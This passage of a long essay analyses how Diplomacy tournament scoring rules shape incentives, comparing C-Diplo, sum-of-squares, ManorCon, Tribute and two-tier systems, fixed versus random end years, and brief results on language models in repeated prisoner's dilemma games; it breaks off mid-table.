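Some organizers have tried to reduce the difference in score between places. Detour 98F, described in *Tournament Scoring*, gives one point per center, four, three, two and one points for the first four places, and a bonus equal to the leader's margin over second place. It then converts each player's points to a percentage of the table's total. If the three missing powers were eliminated before 1905, B gets 26.9% from the draw, 34.7% after taking three centers from C, and 40% after taking them from A. B's best option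 is still to attack the leader, A, but attacking its ally, C, is now a reasonable second choice.

Super Pastis, another French-style system in *Tournament Scoring*, gives runners-up extra points if they finish within three centers of the leader. In one example, England scores 91 with 12 centers and Russia scores 40 with 9. If Russia takes one center from England, their scores become 80 and 51. Under C-Diplo, the same capture would move only one point from England to Russia, because they would still be first and second.

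### Players with no place to win

D has no realistic chance of catching C and gets four points from the draw. D can gain or lose only a point at a time, but its centers may be worth far more to another player.

Suppose a game is about to end with the centers split 11-10-8-5. Under C-Diplo, the fourth-placed power has six points. If it lets the second-placed power take two of its centers, it loses two points, while the second-placed power rises from 25 points to 51 and the leader falls from 50 to 26. Under plain center-count scoring, the same gift would transfer only two points and leave the leader's score unchanged.

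The kingmaker gains nothing from deciding who wins, so any reward has to come earlier, perhaps as protection or help in overtaking the power above it. If it has already been attacked and has nothing left to bargain for, it may choose the player it dislikes least. Calhamer worried that giving victory to the largest power would lead to this.

When British players first met C-Diplo, at EuroDipCon in 1998, some complained that they had been leading until someone gave away centers in the last season and put another player on top. Harris had little sympathy, because he thought that players don't throw games against someone they think has played well, and that anyone who lost a lead this way had probably been less diplomatic than the eventual winner. He added that the complaints came mostly from players who were unlikely to win tournaments, while stronger players adapted. Phil Day, who won the first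 World DipCon, finished fifth in his first C-Diplo game, then third, second and first in the next three, though he said afterward that he preferred other systems.

A leader cannot keep every player friendly, and the players best placed to decide the game may be the ones the leader had to attack to get ahead. Harris may still be right that good diplomacy reduces the danger.

A trailing player's incentive to keep fighting depends on the point gaps between places. C-Diplo gives no extra points for fourth place. A tier system described in *Tournament Scoring* gives 7,000 points for first, 6,000 for second and so on down to 1,000 for seventh, plus one point per center, so D would gain as much by overtaking C as B would by overtaking A. Solo winners are placed in a separate tier and compared only with one another. This protects the value of a solo, but *Tournament Scoring* objects that someone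 could win the tournament with one brilliant game and several terrible ones.

### Unfinished games and the aim of Diplomacy

Organizers use center counts and ranks largely because they must compare unfinished games. The scoring notes for *The National Diplomacy Championship Finals 1995* predicted few outright victories, more agreed draws, and some games still unresolved at the end date, but every game would have a chart of supply centers. The notes also argued that 12 centers mean something different for the largest power than for one far behind a rival with 16, so the scoring adjusted for how the other powers had done.

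A player in *Two Tier Scoring*, a webDiplomacy discussion, explained why this matters most in face-to-face tournaments. Games there usually stop while players are still hard to eliminate, and most end with five survivors. Draw-size scoring would give nearly everybody 20% and leave the organizer without a winner.

Harris also preferred C-Diplo because players can easily work out their scores and know from the start that they need to finish with more centers than anyone else. Games at French tournaments ended in the game year 1907, after about three and a half hours, which he thought suited beginners. An experienced player could ally with a newcomer and finish ahead by 11 centers to 10 without needing to stab the newcomer, who would survive, feel that he had nearly won, and come back.

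This works only while the newcomer is content with second place. Once he understands the point table, he can see that taking one center from his ally would raise his own score from 25 to 50. Harris also credited the system with helping France attract more players than other European countries, but the scoring may have contributed little, since French organizers held tournaments at universities and a games fair, where they could reach many potential recruits.

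His other argument, about the balance of power, is that first place is worth so much that the others have a reason to attack whoever leads, so the lead keeps changing hands. Harris recalled Calhamer telling the first World DipCon that early test games had gone the same way. The C-Diplo table supports this for B, which gains far more by attacking A than by attacking anyone else. C and D have much less reason to join in, because their scores stay the same if B takes three centers from A.

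The main objection is that these rules reward players for something other than winning Diplomacy. *How to Play Diplomacy (part 3)* explains that Calhamer wrote his 1974 essay mainly in response to the "Strong Second" system, which gave credit for second place. *Tournament Scoring* similarly complains that center counts lead players to collect centers and widen the gap to the next player, and make surviving with one center hardly better than being eliminated. The same series accepts that the resulting games are less likely to be dull, because players take more risks.

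These scores can also discourage moves that would help a player win a longer game. To reach 18 centers, a power usually has to get units across the main stalemate line, and it may have to give up a center to do so. In a discussion started by teccles, one player argued that a power with eight centers that has crossed the line is much better off than one with nine that has not. If the game stops that year, center-count scoring gives the power with nine the higher score, and rank-based scoring may put it a whole place ahead.

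Supporters can point to the published rules. Diplomacy World (2020), a magazine for players, traces the idea to the 1961 rulebook, which recommended a time limit and made the player with the most pieces at that point the winner. The 1959 rulebook had treated such a game as a draw among all survivors. The 1961 rule, known as the "Short Game," stayed in the rulebook for 39 years, so tournament organizers did not invent the goal of being the largest power at a fixed time. But the rule determined only a winner and gave no points for second or third place.

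Organizers also disagree about whether more centers mean a better result. In a later issue of Diplomacy World, a supporter of center counts recalled arguing with Manus Hand, who ran the ARMADA tournament. Hand thought that a player who survived to a draw with one center had done better than one who finished with 17, because the first had stopped a solo and the second had failed to get one. The writer mocked this view for years before deciding that it made sense if success was measured by the size of the draw. He still preferred to count centers, and thought that bonuses for leading or for rank fit well with center counts.

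## Sum-of-squares scoring and its variants

Sum-of-squares scoring also rewards supply centers, but a power's score depends on how the other players divide the rest of the board. A solo still gives 1 to the winner and 0 to everyone else. In a draw, a power with Cᵢ centers gets

Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²).

Eliminated powers have no centers, so they add nothing to the sum. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* gives the rule in this form, and AI researchers have used it widely. A player in the discussion started by teccles first saw the rule in the late 1990s in Australia, where organizers soon dropped it, and recalled that Chicago players took it up around 2010. In *Diplomacy World* (2020), Brandon Fogel wrote that sum-of-squares had since replaced draw-size scoring as the most popular system in North America.

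In the invented position, the squares of 14, 10, 7 and 3 are 196, 100, 49 and 9, which add up to 354. A therefore gets 196/354, or 55.4%, with 41% of the centers, while D has 9% of the centers and gets 2.5%. The scores for each outcome, in percent, are:

| What happens | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four accept the draw | 55.4 | 28.2 | 13.8 | 2.5 |
| B takes three centers from its ally C | 50.3 | 43.3 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
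| B eliminates D | 47.3 | 40.8 | 11.8 | 0 |
| B takes three centers from the leader A | 34.8 | 48.6 | 14.1 | 2.6 |
| C accepts A's offer, and A wins | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the victim matters

B finishes with 13 centers after any of its three attacks, so the top of the fraction is always 169. The difference comes from the bottom. If power i takes one center from power j, the sum of squares changes by

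(Cᵢ + 1)² − Cᵢ² + (Cⱼ − 1)² − Cⱼ² = 2(Cᵢ − Cⱼ + 1).

The larger the victim, the smaller the new sum, and the more the attacker's centers are worth. When B takes one center from A, the sum falls by 6, from 354 to 348. When B takes one from C it rises by 8, and from D by 16. The same calculation for every pair of powers gives these gains, in percentage points, for a single captured center:

| Attacker | From A | From B | From C | From D |
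|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6.4 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| B | 6.5 | – | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| C | 4.9 | 4.4 | – | 3.7 |
| D | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | – |

Because an attack changes the sum, it also affects the scores of players who take no part in it. If B eliminates D, A loses 8 points and C loses 2, whereas under draw-size scoring both would gain. A leader does best when its opponents are small and roughly equal. With 14 centers, it gets 66.2% against four powers with five each, but 49.5% against two powers with ten each.

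Captainmeme, a critic of draw-size scoring, considered this the reason for squaring. In *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, he argued that a player who wants a solo needs divided opponents, which a score proportional to centers would ignore. Peregrine Falcon, another player in the discussion, replied that divided opponents are only a means to a solo, and that the solo already gives players enough reason to want them divided.

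A player can lose points by helping to eliminate another power. Suppose four powers have 14, 9, 7 and 4 centers. The second-largest power takes one center from the smallest, and the leader takes the other three. The second-largest power now has 10 centers, but its score falls from 23.7% to 22.8% because the leader has grown to 17. A player named Theodoric noticed this in his first sum-of-squares game and complained in *Moderate scoring systems* that it was hard to tell whether a move would improve his score.

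### How strong is the pressure on the leader?

B gains 20.3 points by taking three centers from A and 15.1 by taking them from C. If a failed attack changes nothing, B should attack A as long as that attack is at least 74% as likely to succeed as an attack on C. The scoring does favor attacking A, but an ally's centers may be much easier to take.

The leader can also retaliate. If A recaptures one center after B's attack, A and B have 12 each and B's score falls from 48.6% to 41.6%, which is less than the 43.3% B would have kept after an unanswered attack on C. B should therefore attack C if it thinks A has more than about a 75% chance of recapturing one center, or more than a 38% chance of recapturing two. If C could recapture as many centers as A, attacking A would still be better, but this advantage disappears if A can retaliate somewhat more than C. A would still have 11 centers to retaliate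 with after losing three to B, whereas C would have only four.

An attack on C may also let A win. To gain three centers, B can accept up to a 35% chance of that under sum-of-squares scoring, compared with 23% under center-count scoring with the same rule for solos. With squaring, the three centers raise B's score by more than half, so B has more reason to risk weakening the common defense.

To measure such incentives, Fogel listed every way of dividing the centers without a solo, treated each as equally likely, and calculated how the score changes when one center changes hands. A follow-up article in Diplomacy World reports that 93% of possible captures under sum-of-squares scoring are worth more than one point out of 100. The extra gain from taking a center from the leader was only 11% of the theoretical maximum. This was higher than under the other major systems he tested, but almost all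 of it came from the second- and third-placed powers.

The table of single captures shows the same pattern. B gains 1.3 points more by capturing from A than from C, but D gains only 0.2 points more. Fogel pointed out that his measure covers only the next capture and treats rare positions the same as common ones. It also leaves out the larger reason to attack A, which is to stop a solo.

### The leader's reasons to stop

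If A's attempt at a solo fails and leaves the powers with 10, 12, 8 and 4 centers, A gets 100/324, or 30.9%. Trying is worthwhile only if

p + 0.309(1 − p) > 0.554, so p > 35%.

Under center-count scoring with 100% for a solo, A needed only a 16.7% chance of success to justify trying for one. Squaring makes the draw worth more to A and a failed attempt worth less, so A loses more if the attempt fails.

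The effect is largest just before a win. Suppose the leader has 17 centers and the other six powers have 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2. The leader's share is 289/338, or 85.5%, compared with 14.3% under draw-size scoring. Taking one more center would win the game but add only 14.5 percentage points. If the leader would lose one center to each of four three-center opponents in a failed attempt, its score would fall to 68.7%. It would then need at least a 54% chance of success to justify trying. Its opponents have 2.7% or 1.2% each, and any of the three-center powers could nearly double its score by taking one center from the leader. The leader may therefore want to stop while its opponents want to keep playing.

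High-scoring draws can also earn more over several games than a mix of solos and defeats. *Tournament Scoring* gives the example of a game that ended with England on 12 centers, Russia on 9, Turkey on 8 and Italy on 5. England scored 45.9%. If it had taken one more center from Russia, it would have scored 52.5%, and two results like that are worth more than a solo and a defeat.

Peregrine Falcon asked why a player who had failed to solo should get 85% of the points. Captainmeme agreed that the rule could award too much, and suggested a "sum of nearly squares" with a lower exponent. *Two Tier Scoring*, by a player called Mercy, gives a general formula that replaces the square with any power n. Draw-size scoring is the case n = 0, center-count scoring is n = 1, and sum-of-squares scoring is n = 2. At n = 1.5, A would get 48.6%, B 29.4%, C 17.2% and D 4.8%. With any exponent above 1, the leader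 still benefits from divided opponents, but the benefit shrinks as the exponent falls.

Supporters of squaring can answer that a leader with 17 centers has come close to winning. In *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, nopunin10did also calculated the leader's sum-of-squares share at the end of each of the 179 games mentioned earlier, ignoring the rule that a solo counts as 100%. A higher share was strongly associated with a solo, but this is partly because a solo requires at least 18 centers, which pushes the share up. He acknowledged this and said that a better test would use mid-game positions to predict later solos.

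### What a small power has to lose

If A wins, B loses 28.2 points, C loses 13.8 and D loses 2.5, so D has little reason to spend another hour holding a defensive line for the others. D's position is typical. A power with one center gets at most 1/184 of the points, which happens when the other six have five or six centers each, and it gets only 1/546 in a 17-16-1 draw.

Theodoric complained that players with one or two centers had almost nothing to fight for, while stronger players fought over centers that didn't matter for a solo or for securing a draw. Fogel wrote that players with fewer than about three centers often use their units to serve someone else or start thinking about things outside the game. Another player in the draw-size discussion worried that this would give leaders unearned solos.

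D can also threaten to let A win, and it would lose almost no points by doing so. B would lose many more. If B gives D one center to keep D in the defense, B's score falls from 28.2% to 23.7%. The trade is worthwhile for B if refusing would raise the chance of A's solo from zero to more than 16%. A cannot make D a better offer in points, since D would score 0 if A won.

Defenders of squaring have two replies. The first is that switching to center counts may not help much. In the smallest games on webDiplomacy, players compete for 35 points, and one participant calculated that a one-center power would get a single point under either rule. That result depends on rounding and on the size of the bet. Center-count scoring gives a one-center power 2.9% of the points, at least five times its share under sum-of-squares scoring.

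The other reply, from Captainmeme, was that if the scores always add up to the same total, any points a small power receives for surviving become available to the other players when it is eliminated. Giving small powers more points for surviving therefore also gives their neighbors more reason to attack them. Peregrine Falcon disagreed, because center-count scoring gives one-center powers more than squaring does without rewarding anyone else for the elimination itself. Captainmeme's argument does hold for a bonus that survivors share, as in draw-size scoring.

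### ManorCon's constant

ManorCon, a British games convention, used a modified square. For a power with S centers, *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System* defines

P = S² + 4S + 16

and gives each survivor 100 × P divided by the total of P for all seven powers. The total includes 16 for each eliminated power, although an eliminated player gets only 0.1 points for each year played. A solo is worth 75 points, and the rule treats the surviving losers as if they had been eliminated that year.

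In the invented position, P is 268 for A, 156 for B, 93 for C and 37 for D. The three eliminated powers add 48, for a total of 602. The four survivors score about 44.5, 25.9, 15.4 and 6.1. The total of P is always the sum of squares plus 248, because 4 × 34 + 7 × 16 = 248. This constant reduces the differences between scores without changing which victim is best. B's score would rise to 39.8 by attacking A, 37.1 by attacking C and 35.8 by eliminating D.

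The main change is to the smallest powers' scores. In a 17-16-1 draw, the one-center power now gets 2.6 points instead of 0.2. Counting 16 for eliminated powers also avoids the problem captainmeme raised, since D's 16 stays in the total after its elimination and doesn't go to the other players. However, the players' scores add up to different amounts in different games. This matters little at a tournament where everyone plays the same number of rounds, but captainmeme's objection to a changing total would apply to a long-running website ranking.

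### Tribute

Fogel and other members of the Windy City Weasels, a Chicago club, gave up squaring. Their system, Tribute, gives 100 points for a solo and nothing to the losers. In a draw, each player gets one point per center, and the survivors split another 66 points equally. Each of the other survivors then gives the leader one point for every center the leader has above six, up to their full share of the 66. Tied leaders split these points.

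In the invented position, each survivor starts with a 16.5-point share, and B, C and D each give A eight points. The final scores are 54.5 for A, 18.5 for B, 15.5 for C and 11.5 for D. A gets almost the same as under sum-of-squares scoring, but D now loses 11.5 points if A wins. D also loses a point whenever A gains a center from someone else.

B gains 3 points by taking three centers from C, 8.5 by eliminating D, and 32 by taking three centers from A, because it then becomes the leader and collects the payments. The incentive to attack the leader is much weaker for a player who cannot take the lead. In the discussion started by teccles, RoganJosh predicted that such players would try to reduce the number of players in the draw instead. C's score supports this prediction, since it rises by 5.5 points if B eliminates D but by only 1 point if B takes three centers from A.

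Fogel replied to this kind of objection that going from seven survivors to four adds only 7.1 points to each share, while leading the board is usually worth 20 to 40. He advised players to eliminate someone purely for points only if the leader was stuck and they had units to spare. The leader usually benefits from keeping other players alive, because each survivor gives it points. A, for example, would lose 2.5 points if B eliminated D. Peter McNamara, another player, objected that a leader could even lower its own score by capturing a center. Fogel counted 594 such cases among roughly 79,000 possible captures. In all of them, a leader with at least 14 centers eliminated a one-center power, and five or more players had been alive before the capture.

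Tribute protects small powers least when the leader is close to winning and nobody has been eliminated. With the centers divided 17-3-3-3-3-3-2, each survivor owes the leader 11 points but has a share of only 9.4, so the leader takes the whole share. A two-center power keeps two points, which is all it would lose if the leader soloed.

In the first round of Weasel Moot, the Chicago club's tournament, five of seven games unexpectedly ended with players tied for the lead. Second place was worth so little that allies who wanted to stay together had to tie. Some players also said they needed only a top-seven place to reach the final and didn't want to become targets by scoring too well. The Virtual Diplomacy League, which used both systems in one season, had more ties for first under Tribute, with somewhat lower scores for leaders and higher scores for small survivors. These early samples were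 small, and Fogel thought players might still be learning the system.

He also suggested two weaker versions. Half-Tribute halves the tribute. Semi-Tribute does the same, reduces the shared pool to 60 points, and gives the leader a six-point bonus, so the scores in the invented position become 47, 21, 18 and 14. By Fogel's measure, taking the lead is worth an average of 6.0 points under sum-of-squares scoring, 11.3 under Half-Tribute, 15.8 under Semi-Tribute and 21.6 under full Tribute.

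### Two-tier scoring

Two-tier systems separate the leader's score from everyone else's. They respond partly to a problem with draw-size scoring, where a leader who attacks may stop the others from eliminating a weak power. RoganJosh calculated that a player who could secure a three-way draw should risk a four-way draw only if the chance of a solo was at least one in nine. He thought this was low enough that players should nearly always try for the solo. Mercy objected that draw-size scoring still discouraged attempts with a smaller chance of success.

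In *Two Tier Scoring*, jay65536 proposed 180 points for a solo. In a draw, a player who leads by more than one center gets a score set by its center count, and the other survivors split the rest equally. The leader gets 60 points with 12 centers and 6 more for each additional center, up to 90 with 17. These scores match what the leader would get from the best possible small draw, which is an equal two-way draw (90 points) with 17 centers and a roughly equal three-way draw (60 points) with 12. A leader therefore gains nothing by eliminating other players unless it also gains centers.

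Players within one center of the leader share the top tier. In the invented position, A gets 72 points and the others get 36 each. If B takes one center from C, B stays in the lower tier and gains nothing. If B takes three centers from C, it is one center behind A and rises to 54 points. B would get 63 points by eliminating D, or 66 by taking three centers from A. If B eliminated D, C would also rise from 36 to 54, so C still has a reason to encourage the elimination.

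Mercy preferred a simpler rule that gives half the points to a leader with at least 14 centers and splits a draw equally if nobody has that many. In a four-way draw where A has at least 14 centers, B, C and D would each gain 8.3 percentage points by pushing A down to 13, but B and C would gain just as much by eliminating D.

Restitution, a third player, proposed giving anyone with at least 12 centers a share of the points equal to their share of the centers, and dividing the rest equally. Jay65536 objected that this leaves too little for small powers when two others are large. In a 16-12-4-2 draw, the two smallest would each get 8.8%, compared with 17.8% under Jay65536's system. He wanted players to try the systems, because he didn't expect further argument to settle which was better.

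Some players rejected the aim altogether. One wrote that the chance of a solo is already enough reward for attempting one, and that a large power that fails to solo deserves no more than a small power that survives.

### A later compromise

NADF's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024) combines several of these ideas without squaring center counts. Survivors of a draw get ten points per center and split another 60 points equally. A sole leader gets two extra points for each of its centers. A solo winner gets 400 points, and the surviving losers get four per center. B would gain 30 points by taking three centers from C, 35 by eliminating D, and 56 by taking three centers from A.

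The table compares the scores for the invented position, in each system's own points. It also gives the score of a leader with 17 centers when five rivals have 3 each and the sixth has 2, and the chance of success A needs before it should reject the draw and try for a solo.

| System | A | B | C | D | Leader with 17 | Solo | Chance A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 55.4 | 28.2 | 13.8 | 2.5 | 85.5 | 100 | 35% |
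| ManorCon | 44.5 | 25.9 | 15.4 | 6.1 | 63.7 | 75 | 36% |
| Tribute | 54.5 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 83 | 100 | 43% |
| Two-tier (jay65536) | 72 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 90 | 180 | 23% |
| World DipCon 2025 | 183 | 115 | 85 | 45 | 213 | 400 | 24% |

ManorCon reduces the leader's score, but it also reduces the value of a solo, so 17 centers are still worth about 85% of a win and A should be just as cautious as before. Tribute gives D much more to defend but makes A more reluctant to attack. Under the two-tier and World DipCon systems, 17 centers are worth only about half as much as a solo, so the leader has a much better reason to try for the 18th.

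All of this assumes that players work out what their moves are worth. RoganJosh doubted that they do so even under draw-size scoring, and thought that anyone who wanted to change how people play should look for easy slogans rather than fair equations. Mercy answered that players in full-press games can explain the incentives to one another. A player who wants B to attack A can tell B how much B would gain by attacking, though B should check the arithmetic.

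## Announced, hidden and random end years

The comparisons so far treated each attack as the last move of the game, but the victim usually gets a turn to respond. In a truncated game, which stops at a set year even if no one has won, the victim of an attack on the final turn can't respond. If the organizer has announced the end year, every player knows in advance which turn that will be.

### The last fall turn

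Suppose a tournament stops its games after the fall of 1907. If B moves against its ally C that spring, C sees the attack and can respond in the fall. If B waits until fall, C learns of the attack only when the players reveal their orders. The centers then change owners for the last time, and C can retaliate only in another game.

B can also leave centers empty and send its border guards forward, since it has to worry only about attacks ordered for that same turn. It has less to fear from the leader, A, which needs four more centers and is unlikely to capture them all in one fall. A leader with 17 centers would still be dangerous, because it could win through a single gap in the line.

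D's threat to throw the game is also weaker, because it works only if D can see an attack coming and still has a turn left to help A.

B's gain from a last-turn attack depends on the scoring rule. The first three rows below start from the position with 14, 10, 7 and 3 centers. The last row is for a leader with 17 centers against rivals with 8, 6 and 3, on the assumption that the losers to a solo score nothing. The column for C-Diplo, the rank-based system described earlier, is in points out of 100, and the other columns are in percentage points.

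| Last-turn capture | Solo-only | Draw-size | Center count | C-Diplo | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B takes one center from C | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 1 | 5.2 |
| B takes three centers from C | 0 | 0 | 8.8 | 3 | 15.1 |
| B eliminates D | 0 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 3 | 12.6 |
| The leader takes its 18th center | 100 | 75 | 50 | 44 | 27.4 |

Under draw-size scoring, C can trust B on the last turn because C has seven centers and B cannot eliminate it in one fall turn. A power with one or two centers has more reason to worry. Under center-count and sum-of-squares scoring, any undefended center is worth taking. Under C-Diplo, a capture adds little to the attacker's score unless it changes the attacker's place.

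C can make the same calculation and attack B on the same turn. If each takes three centers from the other, both finish with as many as they had before. They may instead keep units at home to guard against each other, which leaves fewer to use against A, so an alliance can become less useful before anyone breaks it.

### Weighing a stab against the years left

An invented example shows how the time remaining affects the decision. Suppose a stab gains g centers at once, but retaliation and the loss of the ally's help then cost the attacker l centers in each later year. With n years left after the current fall, the attacker finishes with g − nl more centers than it would have had by staying loyal. The stab pays if

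g > nl.

Now suppose nobody knows when the game will end, but each year is followed by another with probability d. The chance of at least one more year is d, the chance of at least two is d², and so on. The expected number of later years is

d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d),

so the stab pays if g > l·d/(1 − d). With g = 3 and l = 1, the results are:

| When the game ends | Expected later years | Net centers from a stab |
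|---|---|---|
| Announced, this is the last fall | 0 | +3 |
| Announced, two years left | 2 | +1 |
| Announced, five years left | 5 | −2 |
| Random, d = 0.7 | 2.3 | +0.7 |
| Random, d = 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| Random, d = 0.9 | 9 | −6 |

If players know the end year, loyalty is the better choice with five years left and the stab is better with two. The break-even point is three years. If the end year is random, the choice depends on d, the chance that the game continues for another year. Loyalty is better when d is 0.9 and the stab is better when d is 0.7. The break-even point is 0.75, which means a 25% chance that each year is the last.

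The kind of ending also affects when B should stab. With an announced end year, B's reason to stay loyal shrinks every year. Even when a stab would benefit B now, B would do better to wait for the last fall, when it could take the same three centers without later consequences, provided C didn't strike first. With a constant chance of another year, B's calculation in 1912 is the same as in 1902, and there is no safe last turn to wait for. If a stab is worthwhile at all, B should do it immediately, because the game might end before B gets another chance. A random ending therefore protects alliances only if the game is likely to last. If it is likely to be short, stabs may come earlier than they would with an announced end.

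A hidden end year falls between an announced one and a random one. Suppose the organizer secretly picks a year from 1907 to 1911, with each equally likely, and the players know the range. In the fall of 1905 they expect four more years on average and should stay loyal. In the fall of 1907 they expect two, and stabbing is the better choice. If they reach 1911, they know it's the last year. In most games, keeping the date secret prevents players from knowing which turn is the last, but the expected time remaining still shrinks.

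The model counts centers, so it fits center-count scoring best. Under draw-size scoring, g is usually zero, and a shorter game alone gives B no reason to attack C.

### Why betrayal can move earlier

Suppose B and C both plan to attack in the fall of 1907, and their attacks would cancel out. Neither then gains by waiting for that turn. B could instead attack in 1906 and finish two centers ahead, even after a year of retaliation. C can anticipate this and attack in 1905, for a net gain of one center. An attack in 1904 would bring no net gain, but a player who expects to lose three centers to an ally's first strike might still prefer it.

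Game theorists call this kind of reasoning backward induction. They work out the best choice on the last move, take it as given, and work back one move at a time. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a short proof for a game in which a player can give up an amount c of their own payoff to help someone else. In the last round, a player who helps loses c and gets nothing in return, so a player who cares only about their own payoff refuses. In the round before, everyone knows that nobody will help in the last round whatever happens now, so helping again means losing c for nothing. The same argument applies to every earlier round, so nobody ever helps.

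The best-known example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. If both players know they will play exactly ten rounds, backward induction predicts defection in all ten.

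People don't usually play this way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites experiments in which people's cooperation declined over the game but was still 10–20% in the final round.

The prediction also requires each player to know which round is last, know that the others know, and so on. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had to correct its first version, which compared language models' choices with the backward-induction prediction for a known last round. The prompts had given the models the round number but hadn't revealed that the game would stop after round 15. A player who doesn't know when the game will end and expects it to continue can sensibly keep cooperating. Likewise, if a researcher stops a Diplomacy game in 1907 without warning the players, their loyalty that fall isn't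 evidence of poor strategic reasoning.

### Where the model fails with seven players

In the model, the value of a stab and the loss from retaliation, l, are fixed, but in Diplomacy both depend on the position. An early capture changes the balance of units for every later turn. If B cripples C in 1903, C may be unable to retaliate, and B's advantage may grow each year. In that case l is negative, and more remaining years make the stab more attractive. A capture in the last fall adds to the score, but the game ends before a new unit can fight.

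Other players also respond. A may take advantage of the fighting, D may offer C an alliance, and a player who would have trusted B may no longer do so. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) notes that two-player situations are rare in Diplomacy and that methods for two-player games with directly opposed interests don't carry over. It estimates that 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ combinations of orders are legal on a turn, so nobody can work back through the whole game in practice.

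Backward induction can also fail with more players, because it requires a last move that doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Under center-count scoring, B gains equally from any captured center. Suppose B can take one center from either C or D in the last fall, but not both. In 1906, B can truthfully tell them that it will attack whichever one betrays it. B loses nothing by carrying out the threat, so both have a reason to believe it, and B can protect itself in 1906 even though everyone expects attacks in 1907.

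Similarly, a player with nothing left to gain, such as a fourth-placed power under C-Diplo, can promise to hand first place to whichever rival treats it best. This gives the contenders a reason to treat small powers well until the end.

Backward induction is a poor guide to when alliances will end in a seven-player game, but its first step, which concerns the last fall turn, is more reliable. A player who cares only about a center-based score has little reason to leave an undefended center alone on that turn.

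### What a short game leaves out

Stopping early also makes solos less likely. Most powers start with three centers and need another 15 to win. A game that stops at the end of 1907 has only seven fall counts, so one of these powers would have to gain more than two centers a year on average. The required average falls to about 1.4 if the game stops in 1911, and to 0.6 if it stops in 1925, as it does in one benchmark for language models.

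Players who expand quickly benefit most from an early stop. *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum*, written by a tournament judge, argues that much of the skill in Diplomacy lies in balancing captured centers against the hostility they provoke. In a typical mid-game position, several weaker powers are resisting a dominant one. If play stops there and the organizer counts centers, the dominant power keeps its gains without having to survive the response. In the model's terms, stopping keeps g and removes l. A more careful player may have fewer centers but better relations with the neighbors, which the count does not measure.

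It's less clear which countries gain. In *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments*, Townsend wrote that Russia won the most postal games, which people played to a conclusion, but that Russia could not repeat this in tournaments because it ran out of time. He ranked Russia among the top three countries by post and in the middle of the field in tournaments. He also attributed the difference to Russia's need for two alliances, which it can maintain more easily by post. Turkey rose from the middle of the field by post to just behind France and England in tournaments. Turkey usually grows slowly from its corner of the map, so speed of expansion alone does not explain which countries benefit. Townsend gave no figures for these rankings.

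A game that stops in 1907 may also end before anyone has to break through a stalemate line, hold one against a leader with 16 centers, or persuade three mistrustful neighbors to defend together. Two players with the same score in 1907 could differ greatly in these skills. The judge also argued that, strictly speaking, an unfinished game can't show who played better, because any survivor might still have won. He still accepted center counts as the usual compromise, and estimated that centers account for about 80% of success in high-level games.

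He suggested giving less weight to games that stopped earlier, and looked for a way to measure how close a game was to finishing. One idea was to add up the differences in center count between every pair of powers. The position with 14, 10, 7 and 3 centers scores 138 on this measure, compared with 6 at the start of the game. He acknowledged that a deadlock could score higher than a typical solo. A 17-17 deadlock scores 170, while A's win with 18 centers against 9, 4 and 3 scores 152.

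### Last-turn grabs and their remedies

The same judge complained of the "last year mad centre grab" in tournaments, and was tempted to call time-limited Diplomacy a different version of the game. Townsend had seen players take five or six centers on the final move by colluding with another player, and had seen a player who was certain to win delay the end to look for more centers. Extra centers matter under a scoring system that Townsend described as common, which gives one point per center and 60 more for a win. A winner who goes from 18 centers to 24 raises his score from 78 to 84.

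Townsend's remedy was to count no more than 18 centers. This removes the winner's reason to keep collecting, but it doesn't prevent collusion among smaller powers. If C lets B take five centers on the last move, B goes from 10 to 15 and keeps all five extra points. The cap also doesn't stop ordinary last-turn stabs, since B has only 13 centers after attacking C, well below 18.

He paired the cap with bonuses of 100 points for a win, 31 each for a three-way draw and 22 each for a four-way draw. In the invented position, B would gain three points by taking three centers from C on the last turn but 12 by eliminating D. The bonuses therefore make the smallest power a more attractive target.

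The judge considered replacing the sudden stop with a kind of peace conference. Near the end, players might form binding alliances for the last few years, or vote to deduct points from their enemies, with each player's votes proportional to their centers. This would let C punish B for a late stab. But a player could use the vote to settle a grudge from another game, and the largest powers would have the most votes.

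His other proposal was to let the leader try to form a coalition holding a majority of the centers, and to divide the points equally among its members. If the leader failed, the next-largest player could try. In the invented position, A and D together hold exactly half the centers, so A would need B or C, and either would be enough. Taking a few centers from an ally would no longer raise a player's score directly. The judge didn't expect the system to be ideal. He worried that players would choose partners too late for diplomacy to constrain the choice, and suggested making them choose a couple of turns before the end.

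An organizer could also randomize the ending, for example by playing until 1906 and then rolling a die after each fall turn, but the game could run long. Keeping d at 0.9 means accepting a 35% chance of at least ten more years. At d = 0.7 that chance falls below 3%, but in the example above a player would then gain by stabbing in any year. A tournament with a fixed closing time can't offer a long random ending, and the closing time brings back a known last turn. Games played by software could run for as long as necessary. Random endings would still give some players more time than others, so a fair comparison would need many games.

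### Do language models react to a stated ending?

Several experiments have tested language models in games simpler than Diplomacy. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the payoffs given above. They instructed each model to maximize its total score and gave it the probability that the match would end after each round. The models played one another and ten fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The more successful players gained extra copies in the next phase of the tournament.

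The model of stabbing applies directly here. Defecting against a cooperator gains two points at once, and against an opponent who never forgives, it costs two points in every later round. Defection therefore pays only if the chance of another round is below 50%. The models' cooperation rates were:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
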